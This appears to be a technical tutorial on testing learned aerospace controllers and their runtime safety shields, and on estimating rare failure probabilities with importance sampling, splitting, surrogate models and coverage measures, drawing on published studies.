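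| Controller and shield with faults | Causes that defeat both | The same numbers for each fault, and the time taken to detect it |

When testers fly the controller alone, they can still run the shield in "shadow mode", disconnected from the actuators. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) did this in orbit with the small satellite described earlier. The log records when the shield would have intervened, so testers can find false alarms and missed dangers. They cannot tell whether an intervention would have worked, because the vehicle never carries out the shield's commands.

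To test the shield alone, an adversarial search algorithm replaces the controller and chooses both the commands and the disturbances. Its reward can still account for how likely the gusts and sensor errors are, but not how likely the commands are, because a future network might send any command the interface accepts. Besides low failure margins, the search can look for long computation times, rapid switching, or steps at which the shield permits no command. Starting each flight near the edge of the safe region saves simulation time.

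Random commands are a poor substitute for an adversary because they tend to cancel out, as independent gusts do. If the spacecraft starts at rest at distance 100 and applies full thrust towards the object, it reaches the edge of the safe region after 10 time units at a speed of 10. If its acceleration is instead chosen at random between −1 and 1 in each time unit, its speed after 10 time units is typically about 2, and it may be moving away from the object.

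The most informative way to test the controller and shield together is to fly each sequence of disturbances twice, once with the shield and once without it, and compare the outcomes.

| | Safe with the shield | Fails with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe without it** | Any intervention was needless | The shield caused the failure |
| **Fails without it** | The shield prevented the failure | The shield acted too late, wrongly or not at all |

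Both flights must have the same disturbances. If the simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, an extra draw when the backup starts will change every later gust. Giving each disturbance its own sequence prevents this.

The comparison is a strict test of needless intervention. Intervening half a second before a likely collision is reasonable, even if the vehicle would have missed by a metre. It therefore helps to record how much time remained at each intervention, as Auto GCAS's developers did. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues also suggest recording how many time steps the shield was in control and how much it changed the commands.

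*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) compares simulated flights with and without a shield for an Earth-observing satellite that switches between operating modes. In 1,000 flights without the shield, the satellite always failed well before the planned 10 orbits, usually because it ran out of power. It survived every flight with the shield, which supports a failure rate below 0.23 per cent at 90 per cent confidence by the zero-failure rule. But because every unshielded flight failed, the test could not show how the shield would affect a controller that was performing well.

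**Controller and shield with faults.** Tests have to feed a sensor fault, like the gyro bias in the earlier example, to both the controller and the shield. Because timing also matters, faults during the handover to the backup should be tested separately. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend injecting faults into tests with real hardware but had not yet done so when they published in October 2026. They had stress-tested the satellite's control system in the simplified simulator, using adaptive stress testing and combinatorial testing, which systematically covers combinations of conditions. Behrendt, Mangel and colleagues presented that work at the ASCEND 2026 conference. The team left a full analysis of the shield's performance to a later publication, so the published results from this satellite are stronger evidence about the controller than about the shield.

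Physical tests add errors that nobody had to program. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a network and its shield on drones that moved like one spacecraft inspecting another. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues explain that such tests often shrink distances, so 1 metre in the laboratory might represent 1,000 metres in space. At that scale, a 1-centimetre error in a drone's position represents a 10-metre error in the spacecraft's. This makes the test a hard one of how well the shield handles noise, but it does not check whether the shield's model of the real spacecraft's thrusters is accurate.

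### Computation time on space processors

A filtering shield has to solve an optimisation problem before each command, and radiation-tolerant processors are often slow. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the calculations finish in time. On three commercial processor boards and one radiation-tolerant board, they timed the network alone, the shield alone with random commands, and both together. The task was to inspect another spacecraft, and the shield enforced six limits at once, including ones on distance and speed. They estimated that the system would need to issue at most 10 commands per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each.

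The network, with two hidden layers of 256 nodes, never took longer than 5.3 milliseconds. On the radiation-tolerant board, a filter with explicit limits always finished within half a millisecond when tested alone, and a filter that predicts the backup's trajectory within 10 milliseconds. A third type checks the spacecraft's state one or ten seconds ahead and needs a slower, nonlinear solver. The source of the commands made an enormous difference to its longest times on the same board:

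| Source of the commands | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4–15 ms | 60 s |
| Network with 6 inputs | 4–13 ms | 60 s |
| Network with 11 inputs | 4–7 ms | 62 ms |

The testers stopped the solver at 60 seconds, by which time the spacecraft would have missed about 600 commands. A team that tested the shield only with the 11-input network would have concluded that it always meets the deadline on this board, but the same shield did not always meet it with the 6-input network. Dunlap and colleagues explain that the solver finishes sooner when the controller's commands are already safe. A shield's timing can therefore depend on the controller even if its safety formula does not, and an adversary may find slower cases than random commands did.

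The typical times are averages of the middle half of the measurements, so they leave out the slowest quarter. For a real-time system, the longest time and the share of commands that miss the deadline are more useful. Some commands may take even longer than the longest measured time. For example, if one command in 10,000 is late, a test of 1,000 commands has about a 10 per cent chance of including a late one, but at 10 commands per second there will be three or four late commands an hour.

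Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every configuration except those with the nonlinear solver can run at 10 commands per second, which allows 100 milliseconds per command. Their measurements contain two exceptions, both on commercial boards with random commands and with starting states that might already have been unsafe. The explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds, and the predictive filter once took 543. The 543 may be a copying error, because all the statistics beside it closely match those of the nonlinear filter. The 148 has no such explanation, so the explicit filter also needs a rule for late outputs. The software might repeat the previous command, switch to the backup or let the controller's command through unchecked, and the tester should record which happens.

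### A shield that prevented recovery

A shield can pass its own tests and still disable a good controller. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports such a case in a simulated spacecraft whose shield enforces nine rules written in temporal logic. The model checker Kind 2, which checks a mathematical model of a program against its requirements, had verified that the shield's predictions were sound.

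The learned controller was designed to adapt to faulty actuators. If an actuator pushes in the wrong direction, for instance, the controller infers the fault from the spacecraft's motion and compensates. It recovered from 97.8 per cent of such reversals, while a conventional controller with no knowledge of the fault recovered from none. But inferring a fault takes time, and the spacecraft may look out of control in the meantime. A shield that latched into a safe hold could take over before the controller recovered.

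Shojaei used a statistical method called split-conformal prediction to set a deadline for the controller to recover. In the method's basic form, the tester measures recovery times in simulated flights reserved for this purpose and chooses one of the longest as the deadline. With 99 recoveries, for example, if the tester chooses the 95th shortest time, a new recovery has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the deadline. With this deadline, the controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller did not recover.

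The 5 per cent figure holds only if new faults resemble those in the reserved flights. For faults outside the range used in training, the controller recovered only 57 to 67 per cent of the time, even after retraining. Waiting also reduces the safety margin, so the spacecraft must survive until the deadline and still be in a state from which the safe hold works. A tester can check this by making the controller fail to recover and letting the shield take over at the last permitted moment.

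### What a proof about a shield assumes

The proof behind a shield is a theorem about a model, so it protects the real vehicle only if several assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What testing can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Predictions against a detailed simulator and flight data | Conditions nobody has simulated or flown |
| The state estimate is accurate enough | Estimates against true states, with sensor faults | Faults nobody thought to inject |
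| Commands arrive in time | Computation time on the flight processor | The true longest time |
| The flight starts in the safe region | Starting and handover states | Starts outside the tested range |
| The limits cover every danger | Flights that kept to the limits but still failed | Dangers missing from the simulator |

The first assumption is the easiest to monitor. At every step, the tester can compare the shield's predicted h with the actual h that followed. If the design allows for errors of up to 0.1 and the log contains an error of 0.15, the assumption is false, even if the flight ended safely. A million steps without such an error make the assumption more credible but do not prove it.

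Some gaps in a shield's protection come from turning the mathematics into software. A predictive shield simulates the backup's trajectory only at separate moments, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that the vehicle could leave the safe region between those moments. In the processor tests, one filter predicted 20 seconds ahead in 1-second steps and another in 10-second steps. The coarser version was about ten times as fast on the radiation-tolerant board, but a spacecraft moving at half a metre per second travels 5 metres between checks. Rerunning the same flights with a finer step shows whether the time between checks matters.

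A proof may also cover only part of the region where the vehicle will fly. The shield for the Earth-observing satellite could guarantee its safety requirement from 59.6 per cent of the states in its model. In another 20.4 per cent, no action could guarantee it. The 1,000 successful flights do not remove this limit. A tester could start more flights in those states to find out how dangerous they are.

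If gusts have no firm upper limit, no shield can rule out failure completely, so the designer can only require that the probability of failure stay below some threshold. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always enforce such a threshold and also leave alone every controller that already meets it.

The proof uses an example with two situations. Suppose half of all flights encounter situation A, the other half encounter situation B, and each situation offers an action that always causes failure. The permitted failure probability is 50 per cent. A controller that takes the action only in A meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in B, but a controller that takes it in both always fails. During a flight in A, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in B. If the shield permits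 the action in both situations, the third controller fails every time, but if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a controller that met the limit.

Designers have to choose which of the two properties to give up. A common type of shield permits actions that raise the risk only slightly at each step, but Heck and colleagues show that these small increases can add up to more than the limit. They also construct shields that stay within the limit and become more permissive as they process more recorded flights, though this may take a great many flights. The guarantee still depends on how accurate the disturbance model is.

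## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A worst-case search can find a rare failure within a few thousand simulated flights, but it does not estimate how often that failure will occur. A Monte Carlo campaign provides that estimate but needs about 77 million flights in the running example. Importance sampling finds failures in fewer flights than Monte Carlo and also estimates how often they occur. The tester draws disturbances from a proposal distribution under which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for how much more often the proposal produces it. If the proposal makes a certain gust 1,000 times as common as it is in real flight, a failure caused by that gust counts as a thousandth of a failure.

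### The weighted estimate

Let F(W) be 1 if the disturbance sequence W ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of F over the disturbance model p:

P(failure) = ∫ F(W) · p(W) dW

Multiplying and dividing by the proposal's density q(W) changes nothing:

P(failure) = ∫ F(W) · [p(W) / q(W)] · q(W) dW

The right-hand side is the average of F(W) · p(W)/q(W) over flights drawn from q. The tester therefore simulates N flights under q and computes

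estimate = (1/N) · sum of F(W) · w(W), with w(W) = p(W) / q(W)

The estimate is unbiased for any q that can produce every failing sequence, which means that its average over many repeated campaigns equals the true failure probability. The estimate from a single campaign can still be far off, and how far depends on q.

The best possible proposal is

q*(W) = F(W) · p(W) / P(failure)

The ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling produces only failures, in proportion to how likely they are in real flight. Every weight then equals P(failure), so one simulated flight would give the exact answer. A tester can only approximate this distribution, because its formula contains P(failure) and requires knowing in advance which sequences fail. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), Lipkis and Agogino of NASA's Ames Research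 Center point out that adaptive stress testing looks for the peak of this distribution. The most likely failure it finds is therefore a natural place to centre a proposal. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers failure probability estimation and includes implementations.

A good proposal is harder to find for long flights. The weight of a flight is the product of p/q over its time steps, so small mismatches between p and q multiply. If a proposal shifts 50 gusts that have no bearing on the failure by half a standard deviation each, the tester would need about 300,000 times as many flights for the same precision.

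### One failure mode or both

In the running example, the pair fails if Z exceeds 4.75, because the shield switches too late, or if Z falls below −5.0, because the backup controller saturates. A search for the likeliest failure returns Z = 4.75, so the tester draws Z from a bell curve centred there, with standard deviation 1. The weight is

w(Z) = exp(11.28 − 4.75·Z)

which is 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ at the threshold and smaller beyond it. About half of the flights now fail. The probability of late switching, 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, comes out with a relative error of 10 per cent after about 540 flights. Plain sampling would need 98 million.

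But in practice this proposal will never draw the saturation failures, because the chance that a flight has Z below −5.0 is about 10⁻²². Such a flight would have a weight above 10¹⁵, and a campaign that contained it would give an estimated failure probability in the trillions. The estimate is unbiased only because the average includes these campaigns. The campaigns that people actually run will give about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is 22 per cent below the true total of 1.30 × 10⁻⁶.

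More simulation makes this problem worse in one respect, because the estimate becomes more precise but still converges on the wrong value. After 54,000 simulated flights, its relative sampling error is down to 1 per cent.

The tester can fix this by sampling from a mixture, drawing half of the flights from a bell curve centred on 4.75 and half from one centred on −5.0, and using the density of the whole mixture as q when computing every weight. About 740 flights then give the total failure probability to within 10 per cent. If the disturbance is a sequence of gusts, the tester has to pick one of the two curves for the entire flight. Lipkis and Agogino warn that choosing afresh at each step would mix pushes to the right with pushes to the left, so the flight would not move consistently in either direction.

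### The cross-entropy method

A real tester does not know where the centres belong. The cross-entropy method finds them by repeated fitting. Its principle is to choose, from some family of distributions, the member closest to the ideal proposal, which amounts to fitting the family to a sample of failures. This is circular, because the tester needs a good proposal to obtain the failures. The method gets around the problem in stages:

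1. Start with the disturbance model as the proposal and simulate a batch of flights.
2. Keep the tenth of the flights with the lowest failure margins, whether or not they failed.
3. Fit a new proposal to these flights, weighting each by p/q.
4. Simulate a batch from the new proposal and repeat until at least a tenth of the flights fail.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

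The main choice is the family of distributions. With two failure modes, a single bell curve must either concentrate on one or stretch across both. Stretching works well in the running example, where the bell curve closest to the ideal has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 4.2 and needs about 2,500 flights for a relative error of 10 per cent. But if Z is the combined effect of 50 gusts and the proposal stretches each gust's distribution that much independently, the number of flights rises by a factor of more than 10²³.

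*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a proposal that settled on one failure mode. The test used a controller that balances a pendulum while random torques push it, and the pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The paper's version of the cross-entropy method used the same distribution at every time step, regardless of the pendulum's state, and learned to push in only one direction.

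Their own method makes the proposal depend on the state. A small neural network maps the current state to the mean and spread of the next disturbance, so the disturbance can push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. To train the network, they keep a set of simulated flights and repeatedly draw a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. They are more likely to accept a replacement if it ends in failure, or nearly does, and has a high weight. The network then learns to imitate the flights in the set.

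Delecki and colleagues also tried the methods on a model of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, the shield described in the first section. The aircraft starts at 578 feet, pitched down 27 degrees and rolled 22 degrees. The disturbances are errors in its measured attitude and rotation rates over 200 steps. The table gives the mean and spread of the error relative to the true failure probability over ten trials of 50,000 flights each.

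| Method | Pendulum (true value 2.0 × 10⁻⁵) | F-16 (true value 6.6 × 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | −39% ± 99% | +39% ± 88% |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% ± 5% | +63% ± 175% |
| State-dependent proposal | −4% ± 6% | +6% ± 10% |

The cross-entropy result for the pendulum shows the running example's mistake in a real experiment. It underestimates the failure probability by about half, even though its spread is only 5 per cent. The "true" values come from 10 million plain simulations, which produced roughly 200 pendulum failures and 660 F-16 failures, so they are uncertain by about 7 and 4 per cent. The remaining errors of the state-dependent method are therefore hardly distinguishable from zero.

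The trained proposal also showed how the shield fails. It increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft would have begun to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. An engineer could respond by measuring roll more accurately or starting the rescue earlier.

### Learning from weaker controllers and from searches

Training a controller produces many earlier versions that fail more often than the final one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the failures of these versions to build a proposal, by training a network to predict f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x. In one test case, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing. The final controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 300,000 random tests, as many episodes as the whole training run, could have produced only two or three falls.

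When the tester controls only the starting condition x and other randomness still decides whether the episode fails, the best proposal distribution is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), where p(x) is the probability of starting from x in normal operation and f(x) is the probability of failure from there. If one starting posture is 100 times as likely to lead to a fall as another, the tester samples it 10 times as often, relative to how common each posture is. This leaves some tests for conditions that seldom cause a failure but are common enough to affect the overall failure probability.

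| | Humanoid | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure | 3,100 times fewer episodes | 198 times fewer |
| Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 | 750 instead of 11,000 |

The saving in flights is much smaller for estimation than for search, because a search needs only one failure, while an estimate needs flights from every important group of failures. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller. With plain sampling, 36 versions never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. The weighted estimates identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one the tester would have chosen using plain sampling.

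The approach relies on the final controller failing in ways similar to earlier versions. If the last stage of training introduced a new kind of failure, the earlier versions provide no examples of it. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. Running both methods at most doubles the amount of testing.

Lipkis and Agogino start with the adversary trained by adaptive stress testing. At each step, their proposal draws a disturbance from the disturbance model and, 95 per cent of the time, adds the adversary's push. They tested the method on a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which gusts blow an aircraft sideways as it approaches a runway and it makes no corrections. The true probability of missing the runway is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so plain sampling would need over a trillion approaches to produce one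 failure. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million weighted flights, they estimated the probability at 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

This estimate is the right order of magnitude for an event that plain sampling could never reach. But its standard error is over 40 per cent of its value, even for a flight of ten steps with no controller. Lipkis and Agogino also found that estimates from partly trained adversaries were consistently too low. A tester should therefore train the adversary for longer and treat the estimate as a lower bound until it stops changing.

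In slides on the same work, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) describe a successor that avoids the unstable weights by using the adversary to start a Markov chain, a sequence of flights in which each is a random modification of the last. They also report that an adversary trained against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, produced a failure in 97 per cent of its flights. Those failures are useful to study, but the high rate is little evidence that the probability estimate is accurate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that hitting the failure region more often does not by itself give a better estimate than plain sampling. In the running example, the proposal that misses every saturation failure still fails on half of its flights.

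### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids weights altogether by breaking one very small probability into several moderate ones. The tester chooses a falling series of failure margins, L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K > 0, and writes

P(m ≤ 0) = P(m ≤ L₁) · P(m ≤ L₂ | m ≤ L₁) · … · P(m ≤ 0 | m ≤ L_K)

Each factor after the first is the chance that a flight already below one level is also below the next. The algorithm estimates the factors in order:

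1. Simulate a batch of flights from the disturbance model, and set L₁ so that a tenth of them fall below it.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the batch is full again.
3. Change the disturbances of each copy slightly, using random steps that respect the disturbance model, and keep a change only if the new flight is still below the level.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until at least a tenth of the flights fail.
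5. Multiply the fractions.

In the running example, five levels each pass a tenth of the flights and a final step passes 13 per cent, so the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵ × 0.13 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. If the flights at each stage were independent, a relative error of 10 per cent would take about 31,000 flights. The true number is higher because copied flights resemble their originals and so are not independent.

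The tester's main choice is the spacing of the levels. If the levels are far apart, few flights reach the next one and can be copied, but placing them close together requires more stages. The size of the random changes also matters because large changes usually lift the flight back above the level, while small ones leave the copies nearly identical.

Splitting can also lose a failure mode. In the running example, the lowest tenth of the margins belongs to flights with Z above about 1.5 or below about −1.8, so both modes have survivors after the first stage. From then on, a flight can't cross from one side to the other in small steps, because the flights in between have margins that are too high. If the batch is small and one side loses all its survivors, the run loses that mode for good. A failure caused by an abrupt change in the network's output is even easier to miss, because its neighbours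 may have large margins, in which case the algorithm discards them at the first level.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with gradual ones. A flight that has not failed stays in the batch with a probability that shrinks as its margin grows, and each stage makes it shrink faster. The method also uses the gradient of the margin to move flights towards failure, and a neural network reshapes the space of disturbances so that the random steps explore it more easily.

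One test of neural bridge sampling compared two rocket designs landing on a pad of 15-metre radius, in gusts described by 100 numbers. The required failure probability was below 10⁻⁵. For the better rocket, whose true failure probability was 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, all methods had the same budget of at most 100,000 simulations. The typical relative error was about 105 per cent for plain sampling, 18 per cent for ordinary splitting and 10 per cent for neural bridge sampling. Plain sampling showed with confidence only that the worse rocket failed the requirement, while neural bridge sampling showed that both did.

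In another test, in which a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill, ordinary splitting did worse than plain sampling. Other researchers had formally proved that the network succeeds from every permitted starting position if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it then failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures lay in a thin, irregular region that small random steps explored poorly. The typical error was 74 per cent for splitting, 49 per cent for plain sampling and 31 per cent for neural bridge sampling. An estimate from splitting therefore needs checking against plain sampling on an event common enough for both methods to measure, such as a flight's margin falling below a level that about one flight in a thousand falls below.

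### Surrogate models

When each simulation takes minutes, even a few thousand flights may be too many. The tester can instead fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts from the disturbances whether a flight will fail. Weighting these predictions by how probable the disturbances are under the disturbance model gives an estimate of the failure probability. The tester's main choice is which flight to simulate next.

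*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate and chooses three flights in every round. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one is drawn at random from the predicted failure region. All three favour conditions that are likely in real flight, although this preference weakens over time for the first two.

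The researchers applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, a component of an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure when the network missed the runway in an image. In 999 simulations they found 571 failures and estimated a failure probability of 0.58 per cent. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of simulations. The estimate settled after just over 400 simulations.

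Moss and colleagues also tested leaving out some of the three choices. On a problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer, 90 simulations with all three gave an average error of 4 per cent. With boundary refinement alone the error was 94 per cent, because the algorithm kept tracing the edge of one region and neglected the other.

A surrogate is much better suited to estimating a probability of one in 200 than one in a million. In the running example, a surrogate that puts the late-switching boundary at 4.65 instead of 4.75 overstates the probability of that failure by 63 per cent. Taking more draws from the surrogate would not reduce this error, since they all use the same misplaced boundary. The runway problem also had only two disturbances, which suits a Gaussian process.

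### Checking the weights

Testers commonly check a weighted estimate in three ways.

The **effective sample size** is the number of equally weighted failures that would carry the same information. It equals (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), with both sums taken over the failing flights. A value of 5 from 300 failures means a handful of flights determine the estimate.

**Largest weight.** If one flight contributes 40 per cent of the total, another campaign will probably give a very different result.

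**Agreement between proposals.** The tester repeats the estimate with a different proposal and compares the answers.

The table applies these checks to the running example. For the last check, the tester moves the centre of the late-switching proposal from 4.75 to 5.0.

| | Centred on late switching only | Centred on both modes |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 540 | 740 |
| Typical estimate | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁶ |
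| Relative standard error | 10% | 10% |
| Effective sample size | 85 | 88 |
| Largest share from one flight | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Estimate with the centre moved | Agrees | Agrees |
| Actual bias | 22% too low | None |

All three checks look equally good in both columns because they use only the failures that the campaign drew, so a failure mode that it never drew cannot affect them. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that a proposal that misses part of the failure region can systematically underestimate the probability without any visible sign. Its method first learns the shape of the failure region and then places a centre at each locally most likely point in it, which generalises the two-centred mixture above.

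Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal distribution must have covered all the important failures, because any that it badly undersampled would have had enormous weights and made the estimates erratic. This reasoning applies only to failures that a campaign draws at least occasionally. Their conclusion is still well supported, mainly because they could compare the estimates with up to 20 million plain episodes.

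Agreement between proposals is the most useful of the three checks if the proposals were built in different ways. Two proposals that both start from the most likely failure will miss the same failure modes. If one comes from adaptive stress testing and the other from local searches with random starting points, their estimates will differ when only one of them has found a mode.

### A bound that holds even if a mode is missing

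A tester can limit the error caused by a missing mode by using a defensive mixture, which draws part of the sample from the original disturbance model. If a share α of the flights comes from the failure-seeking proposal and the rest from the disturbance model, q is at least (1 − α)·p, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This rules out weights like 10¹⁵, but unknown failures remain rare in the sample. With α at 90 per cent in the running example, the tester would still see a saturation failure only about once in 35 million flights.

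With a cap on the weights, the tester can compute an upper bound that holds for any number of flights, however badly the proposal fits. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one:

bound = estimate + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7 · w_max · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

V is the sample variance of the weighted results, w_max is the cap on the weights, and β is the accepted risk that the true probability exceeds the bound. A proposal that finds the failures well makes V small, so the bound approaches the true value faster than it would with plain sampling.

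They used it to check sets of starting states that engineers had judged safe from a simplified model. In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres for five seconds. The learned failure region missed some failures, so they drew only 15 per cent of the flights from it. With a million flights and an accepted risk of one in a million, the bound on the failure probability was 1.38 per cent. Plain sampling gave 1.43 per cent, and the true value was about 1.37 per cent.

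The improvement is modest, and for much rarer failures the bound is worse than plain sampling. The last term does not depend on how good the proposal is. At 90 per cent confidence it is at least 7/N, so supporting a limit of one in a million takes at least 7 million flights, compared with 2.3 million under the zero-failure rule. The bound needs this many flights because its guarantee covers failure modes nobody has found. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of flights only by assuming that the proposal covers every mode that matters, and no formula applied to the weights can establish that it does.

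Lipkis and Agogino therefore suggest reporting an upper bound from plain sampling alongside the weighted estimate, even if plain sampling produces no failures. In the running example, the 540 weighted flights would give an estimate of the probability of failures the tester knows about, and the 2.3 million plain flights would give an upper bound on the total probability of failure, including failures the tester doesn't know about.

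### Errors in the disturbance model

The estimate weights each failing flight in proportion to p(W), its density in the disturbance model. If the model assigns the failing sequences a density five times too low, the estimate is also five times too low. Rare failures come from the tail of the model, where there are few measurements or none, so these weights depend on the least certain numbers in the campaign.

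| Distribution of Z | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.05 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavier tails, standard deviation 1 (Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The heavier-tailed distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as the original bell curve but a failure probability 220 times as high. In 100 recorded flights, the expected number of values beyond three standard deviations is 0.3 under the bell curve and 0.7 under the heavier-tailed distribution, so it is hard to tell the two apart with a data set of that size.

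Small dependencies between time steps have similar effects. Suppose again that Z is the sum of 50 gusts divided by √50, and that the model treats the gusts as independent. If each pair of gusts actually has a correlation of 0.004, the standard deviation of Z is 1.1 and the failure probability is eight times the estimate. Lipkis and Agogino mention that neglecting correlations between steps can cause random sampling to miss a real failure mode altogether.

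With importance sampling, the tester can explore such errors without simulating new flights. The tester keeps the existing flights and recomputes their weights with another disturbance model in the numerator, which gives a new estimate. But the original proposal has to cover the failures that matter under the new model. Flights drawn for the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 can also be used for a standard deviation of 1.1, but they contain too few extreme values to give a reliable estimate for the heavier-tailed distribution.

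The best-documented disturbance models in aviation are those for collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues describe the models used for ACAS X, which regulators have since accepted. Modellers built them from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models represent dependencies between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. Testers use importance sampling and the cross-entropy method with these models to estimate the risk of a near mid-air collision. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

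Most learned controllers are closer to the second situation. The runway detector's estimate of 0.58 per cent, for example, assumes that approach angles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree, and Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends largely on such choices. A tester in that position can give the decision-maker estimates under several plausible disturbance models. In the running example, the largest estimate is more than 200 times the smallest, so a sampling error of 10 per cent hardly matters by comparison.

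## Judging how much the tests have covered

If a test campaign never samples a failure mode, the tester cannot tell from the weights that the mode is missing. A worst-case search can overlook a mode just as easily. The tester therefore needs a measure of what the tests have left out. Engineers call this coverage, but they use the word for two quantities that can differ widely.

**Condition coverage** is the share of possible conditions that the tests have tried. **Failure coverage** is the share of the total failure probability that comes from failure modes the tests have already found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) draws a similar distinction for software testing, borrowed from ecology. Ecologists surveying a forest may find only a small share of its species, yet those species may include most of its animals.

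In the running example, suppose the tester considers every Z from −6 to 6 and tests thoroughly from −6 up to 4.7. Condition coverage is 89 per cent. The tester finds that the backup controller saturates, but testing stops just short of the values at which the shield switches too late, so failure coverage is only 22 per cent. With two flights alone, at Z = 5 and Z = −5.5, the tester would find both failure modes and reach 100 per cent failure coverage with almost no condition coverage.

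Testers report condition coverage more often than failure coverage because they know which conditions they tried. Failure coverage matters more for the decision to fly, but testers can only estimate it.

### Filling the space of conditions

Corso and colleagues review two measures of how well a set of tests fills a space. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits between the tests without containing one, so it measures the biggest gap. It is hard to compute for many disturbances, and testers can average the gaps over a grid instead. For each grid point they find the distance to the nearest test, capped at the grid spacing δ, and then compute:

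coverage = 1 − (average capped distance) / δ

The coverage score depends on the grid spacing. Thirteen tests at the whole numbers from −6 to 6 score 100 per cent on a grid with a spacing of 1, but only about 50 per cent with a spacing of 0.5.

Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. It compares the share of tests inside every box-shaped region with that region's share of the total volume, and takes the largest difference. Subtracting this from 1 gives a coverage score. Sparse tests can still score highly if they are evenly spread. For example, ten evenly spaced tests between −6 and 6 score 90 per cent, although neighbouring tests are 1.2 standard deviations apart.

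Neither measure depends on how probable the conditions are, which is an advantage when there are few disturbances. The 13 tests above find both failure modes of the running example, while a Monte Carlo campaign needs about 3.5 million flights on average to find the rarer one. But testing every combination of 13 values for each of ten disturbances would take 138 billion flights, and for the X-43A's 286 quantities the number of flights would have 319 digits.

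Testers can instead measure how much of the space of vehicle states the flights have visited. Lipkis and Agogino warn that it is hard to cover even a small fraction of this space with Monte Carlo methods, especially over long flights. Many states are also unreachable, so the highest possible coverage is unknown. To work around this, testers can track how much coverage grows with each added test and stop when the growth is small, as Corso and colleagues describe. Slow growth may mean that the tests have covered nearly every state they can reach, or that the search is stuck.

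### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing tries every combination of a few settings at a time, rather than every combination of all the settings. The tester divides each condition into levels, such as calm, light, strong and extreme wind. Ten conditions with four levels each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions, and each choice has 16 pairs of settings, which makes 720 pairs. Each flight sets all ten conditions and therefore covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen flights can cover all 720.

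A covering array of strength t is a list of tests that contains every combination of settings for every set of t parameters. Lanus and Freeman note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that its length grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. For 20 parameters with two levels each, 18 tests cover all 9,120 combinations of three settings. Hiess and Kampel (2025) proved in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* that no shorter list exists, with the help of a computer search that ran for almost 512 days. Testers do not need the shortest list, and standard tools generate usable lists.

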